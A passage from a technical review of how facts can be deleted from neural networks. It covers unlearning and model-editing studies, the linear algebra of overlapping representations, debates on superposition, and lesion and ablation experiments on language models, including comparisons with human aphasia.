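The model will also know other facts that together imply Paris is the capital. For example, the National Assembly meets in the capital, and it meets in the Palais Bourbon, which is in Paris. If there are ten such institutions, you have to block ten inferences. You could make the model forget that each building is in Paris, which would damage its knowledge of the city, or that each institution is in the capital, which would leave gaps in its knowledge of French government.

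Even then, Paris should probably remain the model's most likely answer, because the model still stores the facts that Paris is the largest city in France and that a country's largest city is often its capital. A correct deletion may therefore fail the output standard, as with the lighthouse keeper's heron.

Making a network deny a fact is different from deleting the fact, and it can be unclear how the edited network should answer related questions. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. There are many possible homes and little reason to prefer one, so nobody can specify the correct answer. The answer also depends on what the model believed before the edit, since two rational people with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same news. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had taken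 a model's background beliefs into account.

It is not entirely clear whose beliefs an edit changes. A language model learns from text by many authors, and some researchers think it simulates those authors rather than holding views of its own. If so, an edit might change what the model writes in one author's voice but not in another's. If the model is more like a database, its developers are responsible for keeping its contents consistent.

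### When an edit is too isolated

Hase and colleagues tested how far editing one fact in a language model also changes what the model says about related facts. They generated 204 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) containing 100,000 true facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, a person who had studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. The researchers trained a language model with 83 million weights on this text and used a Bayesian model to calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit.

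Some edits should have changed the most likely answer to a second question about the same person. The model gave the edited answer every time, but it got the second answer right only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated, which should have made "politician" her most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer", but the model did not make that change. It also did not come to accept the statement that the new fact "is true". Its accuracy on comparable facts about other people hardly changed, going from 91% to 90% on one kind and staying at 98% on the other.

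These facts shared one set of weights, as they did in Networks A and B, but the model's answers about them were more separate than they should have been. Changing one fact left almost all the others unchanged, including some that should have changed. The model was small and had little ability to reason, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that edits to a larger model might work better.

### Choosing which supporting facts to delete

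Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to choose the supporting facts systematically. In their example, a model can forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings and still infer it from knowing that Arthur is the father of both, or that Molly is the mother of both. Each inference needs two facts, so there are four ways to block both inferences by deleting one fact from each. The model could forget both of Ron's parents, both of Ginny's, or a different parent for each child, which can be done in two ways.

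Their method searches the model for chains that support the target fact, partly by reading related names off its internal activations. It then looks for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain that it has found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete facts with lower confidence. This settles the choice between Ron and Ginny, but users may still miss a low-confidence fact once it is deleted.

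Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 target facts in each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. They compared it with forgetting only the targets and with forgetting every supporting fact they had found. The table gives the results for one unlearning method that also trains on a retain set. The first score for each model measures how far the supporting chains were weakened, where 1 means all were broken. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

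| Facts to forget | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen, but on Gemma it left many chains at least partly usable. The collateral damage was concentrated near the targets and barely showed on a general knowledge test, where scores stayed within about a percentage point of the original in all six cases.

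Forgetting also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found fewer of the chains for the additional targets. No search is guaranteed to find every chain, and some inferences don't rely on chains of family relationships. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six types of inference, including ones that substitute one name for another. For example, a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France might still name the City of Light as the capital.

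Even completely removing a fact would change only what is inside the model. Bogen and colleagues describe a company that retrains its model to remove a person's records. If a user gives the model that person's address and other public details, it may still guess the person's health correctly because it has learned from data about similar people. Similarly, if you deleted the fact that the president works at the Élysée, a user could supply it again by mentioning it in a question.

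### Ripples that follow the wrong lines

Changing one fact in a model often changes others, which researchers call a ripple effect. Ideally, deleting a fact would also affect the facts that support it, and no others. Some deletions do affect supporting facts, even when those facts are not in the forget set. When Qwen was trained on the target facts alone, scores for broken chains ranged from 0.56 to 0.84, depending on the unlearning method.

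But the effects of unlearning can also spread too little. *RippleBench* (2025) tested a Llama 3 model after several methods had made it unlearn hazardous biology, and measured how much accuracy fell at different distances from the target. Accuracy dropped sharply near the target and, for nearly all the methods, recovered further away. Yet even on the closest questions, which covered the same topics in different words, it fell much less than on the original test questions. The methods seem to have suppressed particular phrasings more than the knowledge behind them.

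Unlearning can also affect facts that have no logical connection with the target. *PrivUn* (2026) studied the unlearning of personal information, including data from the emails of the energy company Enron. Unlearning some of it affected related data, but the effects did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. The paper attributes them to shared representations and concludes that selective forgetting is "fundamentally impossible" without losing related information. Tests of existing methods cannot support a claim that strong, but the results do suggest that a list of logically related facts would be a poor guide to what else will be damaged.

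A measure of entanglement might be a better guide. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they were connected to others in the model. Before unlearning, more entangled facts were easier to recall, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning that lowered the forget set's probability while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, the correlation became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, averaging between −0.14 and −0.25. The paper's proposed explanation is that an entangled fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so it is damaged each time training lowers the probability of one of them.

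With another method, which trains the model on generic substitutes for the text to be forgotten, the correlation weakened but stayed positive. So the same connections can make a fact harder or easier to remove, depending on the method. The negative correlations are also weak. The largest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in what the models still recalled, so a fact's entanglement score is a poor predictor of whether the model will still recall that fact.

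## What does the algebra of overlapping storage allow?

Ramsey and colleagues' Network B could lose the statement that fish have eggs because two of its input units were inactive for every other statement. Few items in a network have units to themselves, but a clean deletion requires less than that. For a single layer of weights, linear algebra gives the exact condition.

### Keys and values

A layer multiplies a list of incoming activations, k, by a grid of weights, W, to produce a new list, v = Wk. We can treat the layer as a memory that returns the value v for the key k. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies this description to language models. For the fact that the latest Olympic Games took place in Paris, the key encodes the Games and the relation "took place in", and the value encodes Paris.

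To delete a fact with key k, we add a change Δ to the weights W so that k returns zero, which requires Δk = −Wk. To leave the other facts untouched, we also need Δkᵢ = 0 for every retained key kᵢ. We can meet both conditions if and only if k lies outside the span of the retained keys, meaning that no weighted sum of them equals k.

1. Suppose k is such a sum, for example 2k₁ − k₂. Then Δk = 2Δk₁ − Δk₂. If the change spares k₁ and k₂, both terms are zero, so Δk is zero too and the fact stays where it was.
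2. Suppose k is not such a sum. Then some part of it, u, is at right angles to every retained key. Write uᵀk for the number you get by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which is zero when they are at right angles. The change Δ = −(Wk)uᵀ/(uᵀk) has no effect on the retained keys, because uᵀkᵢ = 0, and it cancels Wk exactly.

Two keys can therefore overlap heavily and still allow a clean deletion. In the network about apes, chimpanzees and gorillas share units A and B, but only chimpanzees activate C. Setting the weight from C to −2 lowers the chimpanzee's score for liking onions to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while the gorilla's stays at 2. But a clean deletion is impossible if the network must also keep its answers for one animal that activates only A and B and another that activates only C. The chimpanzee's pattern is the sum of theirs, so any weight change that affects the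 chimpanzee also affects at least one of them.

In a space of d dimensions, d keys span the whole space unless one of them is a weighted sum of the others. A layer that must retain more keys than it has dimensions therefore generally cannot delete another item cleanly.

### The deletion that does the least harm

When a clean deletion is impossible, we can look for the change that removes the fact and disturbs the rest as little as possible. One way to measure the disturbance is to add up the squared lengths of Δkᵢ over all the retained keys. Let K be the matrix with the retained keys as its columns, and let C = KKᵀ. C is the covariance of the retained keys and measures how heavily they use each direction. The total disturbance is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, the sum of its diagonal entries.

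1. We want the smallest trace of ΔCΔᵀ for which Δk = −Wk.
2. At the minimum, ΔC must equal mkᵀ for some list of numbers m, which gives Δ = m(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
3. Multiplying both sides by k gives −Wk = m(kᵀC⁻¹k), which determines m.
4. The new weights are therefore W′ = W − (Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because every row is a multiple of the same list. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sets out a widely used formula for editing facts that differs from this one only in installing a new value instead of zero.

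Hu and colleagues also worked out how a deletion affects the retained facts. The value for a retained key kⱼ changes by −p × Wk, where p = kᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). If p is 0.1, the deletion subtracts a tenth of the deleted fact's value from the retained fact's value. The squared disturbance, summed over all the retained facts, is ‖Wk‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k). A deletion therefore disturbs the retained facts more when their keys make heavier use of the direction of k.

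An engineer who knows only what to forget does not have C. The natural substitute is to remove everything along k, but in the ape network this also removed the guess about gorillas.

The inverse C⁻¹ exists only if the retained keys span the whole space. If they don't, C is zero in the unused directions, which together form the null space. Fang and colleagues confine their edits to the null space, using a matrix P that keeps only the part of a list that lies in it. Replacing C⁻¹ with P in the formula deletes k without changing the output for any retained key, provided that Pk is not zero.

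AlphaEdit also penalises large changes. For a single deletion with no earlier edits to protect, its formula reduces to Δ = −(Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk). This removes 90% of the value if kᵀPk is 9, half if it is 1, and none if it is 0. So when a fact's key lies within the span of the retained keys, the least-damage formula deletes the fact but damages others, while AlphaEdit leaves them all intact, including the fact it was meant to delete.

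Fang and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, many more than the layer has dimensions. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that C then typically has no unused directions, so the true null space is empty. AlphaEdit treats little-used directions as unused, so each edit slightly disturbs the retained knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that this disturbance kept growing over 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced AlphaEdit and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

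### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example with more than two overlapping features stores three in a layer of two neurons. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and any two directions are 120 degrees apart. The directions are a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). When a feature is present, the layer's activations are the two numbers in its direction. To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

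If only a is present, the sums are 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU sets both negative sums to zero, so the network recovers a correctly despite the overlap.

Suppose we want to delete a. The three directions add up to zero, so a = −b − c, and a lies in the span of the features we want to keep. Therefore, no change to W can map a to zero and leave the values for b and c exactly as they were. But these are the values before the ReLU, and the final readings depend on how we intervene.

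| Intervention | Reading of a when a is present | Reading of b when b is present | Reading of c when b is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete the weights that read a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Project out the direction of a | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Delete the neuron at right angles to a | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Deleting the weights that read a doesn't change the outputs for b or c. Before the ReLU, the three sums for b change from −0.5, 1 and −0.5 to 0, 1 and −0.5. The algebra requires the change in the first sum, but the ReLU turns both −0.5 and 0 into 0. The deletion meets the output standard but fails the trace standard, because the layer's activations are still (1, 0) whenever a is present, and anyone who restored the deleted weights could read a again.

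Projecting out the direction of a means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along a. In this example, that is the same as deleting the first neuron, and the least-damage formula gives the same edit. Afterwards, the activations for a are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present, so no probe of this layer could detect a. The readings of b and c fall to 0.75, and multiplying their weights by 4/3 would bring them back to 1.

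That correction does not help when b and c are both present. Before the projection, each had a readout of 0.5. After it, their activations cancel out, leaving nothing to read out.

The second neuron is at right angles to a, so deleting it does not affect a. It leaves b and c with the same activations, (−0.5, 0), so the readout for each is 0.25 whichever one is present. The activations still indicate that b or c is present, but not which one. No later adjustment of the weights can separate them, because the layer no longer contains the difference between them. Patients who know that something is an animal but not which animal have a similar problem, though the cause may be different.

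### Why the impossibility matters less in practice

The span condition applies to exact values, but most people who remove something from a network only want its other answers to stay the same. Nonlinear functions such as the ReLU can absorb small changes, as they do here when only the weights that read *a* are deleted.

Sparsity helps too, as it did with French and dogs. If b and c each appear independently in one input in a hundred, the projection causes a serious error in about one in 200 of the inputs that contain at least one of them. If they each appeared in half of all inputs, the rate would be one in three.

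With more dimensions, the harm to each item also becomes smaller. Suppose a layer has 10,000 dimensions and 100,000 retained facts, all with values of about the same length and keys that point in random directions. A clean deletion is impossible, but the least-damage deletion shifts each retained value by only about 1% of its length, because two random directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of 1%. If the network outputs the highest-scoring answer, a shift of that size will rarely change the answer.

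The shifts accumulate, however. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and a hundred deletions disturb each value by about 10%. After ten thousand deletions, the disturbance is about as large as the values themselves. If the shifts tend to point the same way, the disturbance becomes that large much sooner.

### Hiding an item behind a gate

An engineer can also leave the original weights alone and add a unit that blocks one item. In the example with three features, the new unit takes the sum for a, doubles it, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is 1 when a is present and 0 when only b or c is. Subtracting this output from the reading of a brings that reading to zero and does not affect b or c.

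This gate fully meets the output standard for ordinary inputs, but it leaves the weights that read a intact, so removing the gate restores the old answer. A weaker signal can also get past it. If a is present at half strength, the gate's sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the gate does not activate and the network reads a at 0.5.

Some model editors work this way by design. Liu and colleagues describe methods that store new facts in an external memory or an added module without altering the model's original weights. An engineer who uses one of them knows the old fact is still there. It is harder to tell when training has produced something like a gate inside the existing weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the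 knowledge rather than remove it, and the researchers traced some of the effects to mechanisms resembling a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input.

### Random damage and chosen damage

Most simulated lesions are random, but an engineer with a forget set can choose what to damage. The three features show how much difference that choice makes.

Projecting out any direction reduces each feature's reading by the square of its overlap with that direction. The three reductions always add up to 1.5, so the choice of direction affects only how the loss is divided among the features. Projecting out the direction of feature a lowers a's reading from 1 to 0 and the other two readings by 0.25 each. Deleting the second neuron leaves a's reading unchanged and lowers the others by 0.75 each. Projecting out a random direction lowers each reading by 0.5 on average.

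In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, removing one random direction reduces every reading by an average of one part in 10,000. To halve one item's reading through random damage, you would have to destroy about half the layer, which would halve all the other readings too. Removing the item's own direction instead reduces its reading to zero, while the others still lose only about one part in 10,000 on average.

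So the failure of random damage to remove a single item is almost no evidence that a chosen change would fail.

These calculations assume that the items' directions are not aligned with individual neurons. If each neuron stored only one item, destroying neurons at random would remove a few items completely and leave the rest intact. Researchers disagree about how close real language models come to storing items this way.

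### How superposed are real models?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition only in small artificial networks. Hu and colleagues looked for it among the facts in real language models, including several versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. For many pairs of facts, they calculated p, the share of a deleted value that spills over onto another fact. In every layer of every model they examined, most values of p were close to zero but not exactly zero, and a few were much larger. In larger models, the facts were more nearly at right angles to one another.

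They concluded that lossless editing is possible only without superposition. This is true of the exact values in a linear memory. But most facts hardly interfere with each other, so deleting one may seriously harm only a handful of others.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) challenges the evidence that first led many researchers to believe in superposition. Much of that evidence came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in the combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other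 published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also trained improved versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. If superposition were a response to lack of space, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

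Other recent work supports part of this picture. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's workings about as compactly as sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to separate a model's activations into features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. They also found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

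inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that the last experiment covered only one model, and ran a similar test on 23. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, if the loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. But the number of neurons needed was about twenty times as high in the largest model as in the smallest. This matters for removal, because a fact that depends on more neurons gives an engineer more places to change, even if they make up a smaller share of the network.

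The most relevant evidence for removing facts comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Yet making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could see which concepts made up the fact.

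One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the neuron has one clear function, it contributes to two unrelated facts, so switching it off could weaken both.

Even a network with no superposed features can fail the span condition. Suppose a layer represents four features, "Scottish", "Welsh", "lighthouse keeper" and "baker", each with its own neuron. The key for a Scottish keeper plus the key for a Welsh baker activates all four neurons once, and so does the key for a Welsh keeper plus the key for a Scottish baker. The key for a Scottish keeper is therefore a weighted sum of the other three. If the layer's outputs for those three must stay the same, no change to its weights can alter its output for a Scottish keeper.

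A further neuron that responded only to the combination of "Scottish" and "lighthouse keeper" would solve the problem. So even if the individual neurons are clean, whether facts can be separated depends on whether the network has neurons or directions for the right combinations. Cammarata's findings, if they hold up, would make it easier to see what a deletion is likely to damage, but they wouldn't guarantee that the damage could be avoided.

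### Does overlap predict which items are harmed?

If the algebra is a good guide to real models, unlearning one thing should mainly harm the things whose representations overlap with it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, tested this on entities such as people, places, brands and medical terms. They recorded a model's activations at the words of each entity's name and adjusted them so that directions common to most entities did not dominate. They counted two entities as superposed if, in any layer, their adjusted activations had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

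The researchers then had models unlearn entities that overlapped with others not named in the forget set. They used two common unlearning methods on two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Before and after unlearning, they asked the models what each entity was, what category it belonged to and what people associated with it. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

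Averaged over all the tests, scores fell by 0.331 for the unnamed overlapping entities and by 0.082 for unrelated entities. When the researchers filled the forget set with the same number of randomly chosen entities, scores for the same unnamed entities fell by only 0.052. The harm was larger in Llama (drops of 0.33 to 0.57) than in Qwen (0.15 to 0.36).

In Llama, unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of the unnamed entities about as much as its knowledge of the ones it was supposed to forget. The researchers also tried to repair the damage by training the model on the harmed entities while continuing to suppress the ones to be forgotten and pushing the overlapping representations apart. The table shows the average scores across three subject areas and both unlearning methods.

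| Llama 3.1: average score | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities to forget | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Overlapping entities, not named | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated entities | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The comparison with random requests is good evidence that the choice of entities matters, not just their number. It is weaker evidence that overlap is the cause. Li and colleagues matched the requests for size but not for how thoroughly the model forgot the entities. If it forgot the random entities less thoroughly, the rest of the model would probably be damaged less, even if overlap played no part.

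Similarity of meaning could also explain part of the effect. The names of superposed entities shared few letter sequences (an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their average similarity in meaning, as measured by a separate language model, was 0.66. Li and colleagues conclude that most pairs were not obvious neighbours. It's hard to say how closely related they were without similarity scores for random pairs to compare.

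The experiment also concentrated on entities with unusually strong overlap, while Hu and colleagues' results suggest that most pairs of facts overlap very little. Even the strong overlap depended on how the researchers measured it. In a sample of 30 pairs about social groups, the similarity was 0.9996 for the names alone but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The model could evidently distinguish the entities when answering questions about them.

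After the repair, the similarity in questions fell to 0.03, about the same as for unrelated pairs. The model therefore had room to represent the entities with less overlap than the original training had produced. Despite this separation, the average score for the unnamed entities recovered most but not all of what it had lost, and the score for the entities the model was supposed to forget rose from 0.40 to 0.56.

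## What is lost when parts of a language model are switched off?

Most language models are transformers, which have dozens of layers with two parts each. The attention part carries information from one word to another through several parallel units called heads. The feed-forward part then processes each word separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next token. If a researcher switches off a part in an early layer, every later layer receives a different total, and its own output may change as a result.

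### Three ways to switch something off

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero. Suppose a head's output is usually about 10 but rises to 12 when the text is in French. Setting it to zero removes both the information about French and the usual 10, which later layers may need. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, so only the extra 2 disappears. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other text, perhaps 9 or 11. The later layers then receive a realistic value, but the result depends on which text the researcher chose, so researchers need to repeat the test with many texts to get a reliable average.

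Zero ablation can even make a useful head look harmful. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.3. Removing the head would lower the score to 9.7 if the divisor stayed the same. But the residual stream is now smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number. If this makes everything left in the stream 5% larger, the score rises to about 10.2.

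Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this rescaling for one head in a small model, using the tokens the head had helped most. The rescaling amplified the remaining scores on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though that head had been helping.

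### Damage that partly repairs itself

Later layers can also make up for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each attention layer added directly to the score of the model's answer, then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although they had expected it to fall by at least that much because later layers might also have been using the layer's output.

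Later layers made up for part of the loss in two ways. A later attention layer contributed more than before, which the researchers called the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the layer switched off was in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that forces a network to cope without randomly chosen units. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout.

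Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several families of models and found self-repair on ordinary text, meaning that the rest of the model partly compensated for the missing head. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rescaling of the residual stream explained perhaps 30% of the self-repair.

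Part of the explanation may be a pattern that Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in five of seven model families, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*: each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. Suppose one layer adds 5 to a score and the next subtracts 2. If the first layer is removed, the second may no longer subtract 2, so the score would fall by 3 instead of 5. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes began to add in the same direction as the missing layer. They caution that this might be a separate mechanism, since a model never encounters such a state in normal use.

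Self-repair is consistent with subtractivity as Davies defines it, because no new component appears and the remaining weights stay the same. But it contradicts the simpler assumption that damage only subtracts the lost part's contribution. Suppose a model can retrieve a fact through either of two heads, and the second contributes only when the first is inactive. Switching off either head alone leaves the answer intact, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing the fact requires disabling both.

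A backup for only one of two tasks can also produce a misleading dissociation, as in Chater's example of the injured hand.

### Artificial aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In each layer, they set between 25% and 100% of the weights to zero in one of seven matrices at a time (four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part). Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms adapted from clinical tests. Replacing the weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results.

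Damage to the two parts of a layer, feed-forward and attention, caused somewhat different problems. After feed-forward damage, the models more often wrote vague, formulaic or irrelevant text. Attention damage more often caused problems with fluency, such as false starts, and errors in how words would sound if spoken. These differences were consistent across the three model families but small. At least one symptom appeared in 59% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 57% after attention damage, and the largest difference for any single symptom was about 2 percentage points.

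The effects also depended on which layers were damaged. Several problems with grammar were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning after damage in the first half of the model. Problems with fluency and word sounds peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues found this order surprising because meaning seems more advanced than the form of words. They suggest that the last layers may specialise in producing the text because they are closest to the output.

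The damaged models' outputs did not closely resemble patients' speech. The researchers used the same scoring on 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia. Meaning was unclear in 45% of the human texts but only 14% of the models' outputs, and trouble finding words appeared in 22% of the human texts but only 0.3% of the outputs. Models got stuck repeating themselves more often than people did (43% against 11%), partly because they always chose the most probable next token. In a smaller sample checked by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts showed the combination of symptoms that defines a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

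Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion weights, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the difference between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. Bullinaria's networks also became less sensitive to small lesions as they grew.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) found a closer match on a narrower task. They added random noise to the weights of a model that can name pictures, and compared its responses to 175 pictures with those of 88 patients. For six of eight types of response, the model and the patients tended to give that type to the same pictures, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The exceptions were saying a similar-sounding word, such as "mat" for "cat" (0.11), and inventing a word unrelated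 to the right one (0.08). The researchers had predicted both exceptions because the model has no system for assembling sounds.

That explanation is incomplete, since the model did match patients on invented words that resembled the right one, and those errors also seem to involve sound. The correlation for similar-sounding words also reached 0.27 when the damage was in one particular layer. These results show which human errors the model imitates well, but they provide little evidence about whether damage can remove one of its abilities and spare another.

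### Searching for the right lesion

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that produce particular kinds of aphasia, whereas the lesions in *Artificial Aphasias* were not chosen for that purpose. The search included lesions for Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

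The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the types from each other, from healthy speech and from the scrambled text of a broken model. They asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and switched off its attention heads one at a time to see which made the answer look most like the target type. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads together, adding more until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half, and restored any that proved unnecessary. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and in one model it took 101 heads.

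The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared many heads, though they should have involved mostly different ones if grammar and meaning had separate machinery. Across 13 pairs of lesions, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one, and the overlap was three times what chance would produce. The two rankings of individual heads were also almost the same, with a median correlation of 0.93.

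The intended type of aphasia also rarely carried over to other tasks. It appeared in only 1 of the models' 184 answers to new prompts, although their language was generally worse. The search had kept adding heads until one answer to one prompt looked right, so a match on that prompt is weak evidence that the heads serve a particular function. Juola and Plunkett made a similar complaint about neurologists who collect extreme cases.

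Restoring a single head while the model read the prompt usually ended the resemblance to aphasia, but the classifier labeled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled text and only 13% as healthy speech.

The researchers had more success when they left every head on and added a direction to the model's activations, calculated from the difference between transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. The intended type then appeared in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The directions for the two types had a large part in common, but the remaining parts pointed in largely opposite ways. In these models, the difference between the two types may therefore be easier to capture with a direction than with a set of heads.

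### Removing one language

A multilingual model might also be divided by language. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of six models on English, Chinese or French books. They scored each weight's importance for a language by multiplying the weight's size by the total size of the adjustments that training called for. They then set to zero either the 1% of weights most important to the three languages combined or the 1% whose importance was most specific to one language.

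Removing the shared weights severely damaged the models. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The researchers also used the models' activations to predict brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the shared weights reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60% on average.

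As a control, Cui and colleagues removed weights at random. They argue that the comparison separates the effect of losing the targeted weights from that of losing weights in general, but the random removal did not harm the model's language by the same amount. They acknowledge that a model with such high perplexity might predict brain activity badly simply because it is broken, and they suggest comparing lesions that harm language equally.

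The lesions specific to one language were milder and more selective. In a Mistral model, each one reduced the accuracy of brain predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also reduced accuracy more for each other's speakers than for Chinese speakers. The results may partly reflect the choice of books. The English weights came from training on *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and the French ones from training on *L'Étranger* and *Les Misérables*, so some of the "English" weights could be specific to nineteenth-century novels.

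### Removing memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to recite its training data while keeping its ability to reason. Their method relies on curvature, or how sharply the model's errors increase as its weights move from their trained values in a particular direction.

1. Some directions in the weights help with many texts. Moving the weights along them does moderate harm to all those texts, so the average curvature is high.
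2. Other directions help the model recite only one passage. Moving the weights along them does great harm to that passage and almost none to the rest, so the average curvature is close to zero.
3. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove mostly recitation.

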